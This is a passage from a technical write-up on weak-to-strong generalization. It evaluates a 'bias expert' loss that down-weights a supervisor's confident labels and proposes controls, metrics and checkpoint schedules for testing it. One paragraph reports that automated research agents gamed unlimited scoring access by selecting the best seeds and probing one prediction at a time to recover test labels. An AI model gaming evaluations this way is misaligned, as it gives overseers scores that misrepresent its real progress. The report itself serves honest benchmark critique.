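The first is a curriculum, which has a PGR of 0.68. The student trains for two passes on the half of the labels in which the supervisor is most confident, then for three passes on all the labels at half the learning rate. This order is meant to teach the student reliable patterns before it trains on the noisy labels. The discount does the opposite, giving the confident labels the least weight, especially at the beginning of training.

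However, the benefit of confident labels varies between settings. Burns and colleagues found that training only on the most confident 5% to 20% of labels in each class helped when the weak labels were about 60% accurate, but not when they were 70% to 80% accurate. They also found that their weak labels were typically well calibrated, so their supervisors would have failed the covariance test.

A selection rule called Overlap Density, which scores each example on four signals and keeps the best half for training, reached 0.75. One of the signals, based on entropy, is highest at a confidence of about 0.89, because very confident labels may reflect shortcuts and very uncertain ones may be noise. Above 0.89, both this signal and the discount favor less confident labels. Below that, the signal drops as confidence falls, while the discount keeps giving more weight. At a confidence of 0.50, a hard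 label in the product gives an undecided student the largest possible push, but the entropy signal scores that label as low as one with complete certainty.

Two of the other signals favor weak labels that a simple classifier can predict from the student's internal representation of the text, and labels that match those of similar examples. A shallow bias expert would discount many of these labels because they are predictable. The score of 0.75 comes from using all four signals together, so it doesn't show how much the preference for middling confidence contributed.

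The method that reached 0.78, which combines the weak label with the pretrained student's own preference, doesn't assume in advance that confidence is a good or a bad sign. It fits a model of the supervisor's errors, whose estimates depend on four things:

- the supervisor's confidence
- the strength of the student's preference
- how much that preference varies between prompts
- whether the two models agree

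Like the discount, the fitted error model can give confident weak labels less weight if they tend to contradict the student's firm, stable predictions, but it can also give them more weight if they tend to match those predictions. The student trains on the resulting probabilities, and the method refits the error model twice using the trained student's predictions. However, where both models share a bias toward long answers, the method will treat their agreement as evidence that the label is right.

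These scores have limits as benchmarks. Each method combines several changes, and the agents exploited their unlimited access to scoring. Some trained many copies with different random seeds, kept the one with the best score and used it to train the next generation. Others changed one prediction at a time to work out the correct test labels. The researchers could not prevent this with any practical cap on submissions, because the agents used their submissions more carefully.

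The methods transferred unevenly to new settings. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the agents' best method reached 0.94 on maths and 0.47 on coding, while the second-best reached 0.75 on maths but made the student worse on coding. The fitted error model did not clearly improve a production model, Claude Sonnet 4.

A trial should give every method, including the bias expert, the same number of tuning runs. Researchers can choose settings on a small gold validation set and then score each final method once on a dataset not used for tuning.

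### Retraining on the student's confident answers

*Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* provides another baseline and a useful experimental design. Its remedy is to retrain the student on the examples the student is most confident about, which requires neither gold labels nor a list of biases.

In one condition of the study, the supervisor learned from images in which the background usually predicted the class, a shortcut that the student's images lacked. In the other, only the student's images contained the shortcut. Across both conditions, retraining raised accuracy on the group with the lowest accuracy by a relative average of 21% on Waterbirds, 4% on a dataset of faces and 8% on images of cats and dogs. The three cases in which average accuracy fell all came from the condition with a biased supervisor and balanced student data, which is the closest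 to the one the bias expert is meant for.

All the models were image networks in which only the final classifier was trained, so the remedy may behave differently when a language model is fully fine-tuned. The design is easy to adapt to chatbot answers. Researchers could train one supervisor on pairs in which the longer answer nearly always wins and another on pairs balanced for length, then have both label the same balanced pairs for the student. The first supervisor should make many of its confident mistakes on pairs where the longer answer is worse, so the discount would have a good chance of helping. The second would show whether the discount does harm when that bias is absent.

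### Agreement with the supervisor, right and wrong

Accuracy and PGR show whether a method works, but not whether the student has stopped copying its supervisor's mistakes. To check this, Burns and colleagues measured how often the student agrees with its supervisor, separately for examples the supervisor gets right and examples it gets wrong.

The split matters because total agreement can fall for a good reason or a bad one. The table shows three invented students on 1,000 test pairs, of which the supervisor gets 700 right. The ceiling is 90%.

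| Student | Agrees where the supervisor is right | Agrees where it is wrong | Total agreement | Accuracy | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain training | 660 of 700 | 210 of 300 | 87% | 75% | 0.25 |
| Copies fewer mistakes | 650 of 700 | 150 of 300 | 80% | 80% | 0.50 |
| Guesses more often | 600 of 700 | 200 of 300 | 80% | 70% | 0 |

The last two students agree with the supervisor equally often, but one has gained five points of accuracy and the other has lost five. The third student is roughly what plain training would produce if coin tosses replaced about a fifth of the student's answers. A bias expert could easily produce such a student, because it weakens the student's preferences wherever the supervisor is confident.

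In a two-class task, accuracy rises only if the student drops more wrong answers from the supervisor than right ones. When the supervisor is right 70% of the time, the student's rate of agreement with it must fall more than 7/3 times as much on wrong answers as on right ones.

The confidence loss passes this test. Burns and colleagues found that it lowered the student's agreement with the supervisor mainly on the supervisor's mistakes. In a few cases, the student's accuracy exceeded this overall agreement. With two classes, this happens exactly when the student corrects more than half of the supervisor's mistakes.

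For the bias expert, each of the two groups should be split again by the supervisor's confidence. If the method works as intended, the student's agreement with the supervisor will fall most on confident wrong answers and very little on confident right ones. It may rise on wrong answers that the supervisor was unsure about, since these now count for relatively more in training. Also recording the pretrained student's answers would show whether the method preserved knowledge the student already had or helped it learn something new.

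Researchers should report accuracy alongside PGR, because dividing by a small gap magnifies small differences. On SciQ, the gap between the 1.8-billion-parameter supervisor and the ceiling was 9.6 points, so one point of accuracy changes PGR by about 0.10. If two students give different answers on 10% of 2,000 test pairs, the difference between their accuracies has a standard error of about 0.7 points. With a 10-point gap, that standard error is 0.07 in PGR, not counting variation between training runs. *Trust Functions* compares methods with an exact paired test, which is appropriate here because both students answer the same questions.

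### Controls for the effect of confidence

The simplest control shuffles the supervisor's confidences. Each example keeps its weak label, but the expert's probability for that label comes from another randomly chosen example. This preserves the overall distribution of confidence but removes its connection with the supervisor's errors. Shuffling within each class keeps the balance between classes unchanged. If the student does equally well with shuffled confidences, then knowing where the supervisor was confident did not help.

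Another control reverses the discount by giving the expert a negative exponent. At −1, a hard label gives an undecided student a push of c, instead of the 1 − c it gives at an exponent of 1, so confident labels count for more. Researchers can try exponents such as −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1. If the discount really helps, the benefit should grow as the exponent rises from 0, and negative exponents should do worse than 0.

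The table gives the share of the total push that comes from wrong labels, using the calibrated and reversed supervisors from the covariance test.

| Training on hard labels | Calibrated supervisor | Reversed supervisor |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 19.0% | 19.0% |
| Bias expert | 34.5% | 12.4% |
| Bias expert, shuffled confidences | 19.0% | 19.0% |
| Bias expert, exponent of −1 | 15.4% | 20.6% |

Another useful check is to test the method under the best possible conditions, using gold labels to reassign the same confidences so that every wrong label gets a high one. In this example, wrong labels would then supply only 5% of the push. If the student still doesn't improve, a natural supervisor is unlikely to do better. This only checks the mechanism, since the reassignment requires gold labels and couldn't be used in practice.

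#### Matching the amount of training

The bias expert also reduces the total gradient, so any advantage over plain training might come from changing the student less, which a lower learning rate would do too.

To match plain training with product-of-experts training, researchers can measure how far the student's log-odds move from their pretrained values, averaged over the training examples. They can then adjust the learning rate or length of the plain run until the movement is the same in both. Scaling down the loss in plain training is less reliable because language models are usually fine-tuned with Adam or a similar optimizer, which divides each update by the recent size of the gradients and so cancels most of a constant scaling.

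A second comparison is to plot gold accuracy against agreement with the weak labels at each checkpoint, for students trained with and without the bias expert. If both students trace the same curve, the expert has only slowed the student's progress along it. If the curve with the expert is higher, that student is more accurate than a plain student that agrees with the weak labels equally often.

#### Early and late checkpoints

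Since the effect of a fixed offset fades in long runs, the trial should save checkpoints on a schedule set in advance, including some well past the usual end of training. The comparison must not rely on each method's best checkpoint, because choosing it requires gold labels. When the student was much larger than the supervisor, Burns and colleagues found that choosing when to stop by gold accuracy added only about 5 percentage points of PGR under the confidence loss, compared with 15 under plain training. A method that only delays overfitting could therefore look far better than a plain student trained for too long, yet be no better than a plain student stopped early.

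#### Matching the difficulty of the examples

Giving more weight to uncertain labels also gives more weight to hard examples, which could help or harm the student for reasons unrelated to label errors. *Trust Functions* separates these effects in an experiment on chess puzzles. Its method selects labels that are likely to be right, and these tend to come from easier puzzles, so the control is a random sample of puzzles with the same mix of difficulty ratings.

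| Chess accuracy | 1.7B student | 4B student | 8B student | 14B student |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random selection | 22.1% | 27.0% | 33.7% | 38.1% |
| Random, with matched difficulty | 24.8% | 29.7% | 32.7% | 35.9% |
| Selection by trust score | 25.4% | 35.4% | 38.0% | 44.1% |

The easier puzzles account for most of the gain for the smallest student, but none of it for the two largest. A trial of the bias expert could run a similar check by shuffling confidences only among examples of similar difficulty. Each level of difficulty would then keep nearly the same total weight, but within a level the confidences would no longer indicate which labels are wrong.

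### Results that would favor the method

In the strongest result for the method, the student trained with the bias expert would be more accurate on gold labels than both a plain student that had moved equally far from its starting point and students trained with shuffled confidences. Its agreement with the supervisor would drop mainly on examples the supervisor had mislabeled. Its accuracy advantage would shrink with a smaller exponent and become a disadvantage with a negative one. The advantage would also still be present at a stopping point chosen without gold labels.

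Other patterns would point to simpler explanations.

| Result | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| The gain disappears when plain training moves the student equally far | The expert only made training gentler |
| Shuffled confidences work equally well | Uneven weights help, whichever labels get them |
| Shuffling within levels of difficulty works equally well, but full shuffling does not | The student benefits from harder examples |
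| The gain appears only at early checkpoints | The expert delays copying without preventing it |
| Agreement falls about equally on right and wrong answers | The student has lost useful information |
| A negative exponent gives the best student | Confident labels deserve more weight |

Researchers should also compare the trial's results with those of the covariance test, run beforehand on a separate gold sample. If the method helps only in the slices that pass the test, that would support the idea that the discount works by reducing the influence of wrong labels. A gain with a calibrated supervisor would need another explanation. For example, the supervisor's confident errors might share an easily learned cue while its unsure errors are scattered. Researchers could check this by training a simple classifier to predict which of the supervisor's mistakes each student still makes.

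Even a clear gain over plain training would be a modest achievement. Under the assumptions of *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization*, plain training and label refinement (in which the student writes new labels after reading some of the weak ones) both retain an error that more data cannot remove. A method can therefore beat both and still be far from the ceiling. To be worth using, the bias expert would also have to match the confidence loss and retraining on the student's confident answers, which are about as easy to run and need no bias expert in the loss.
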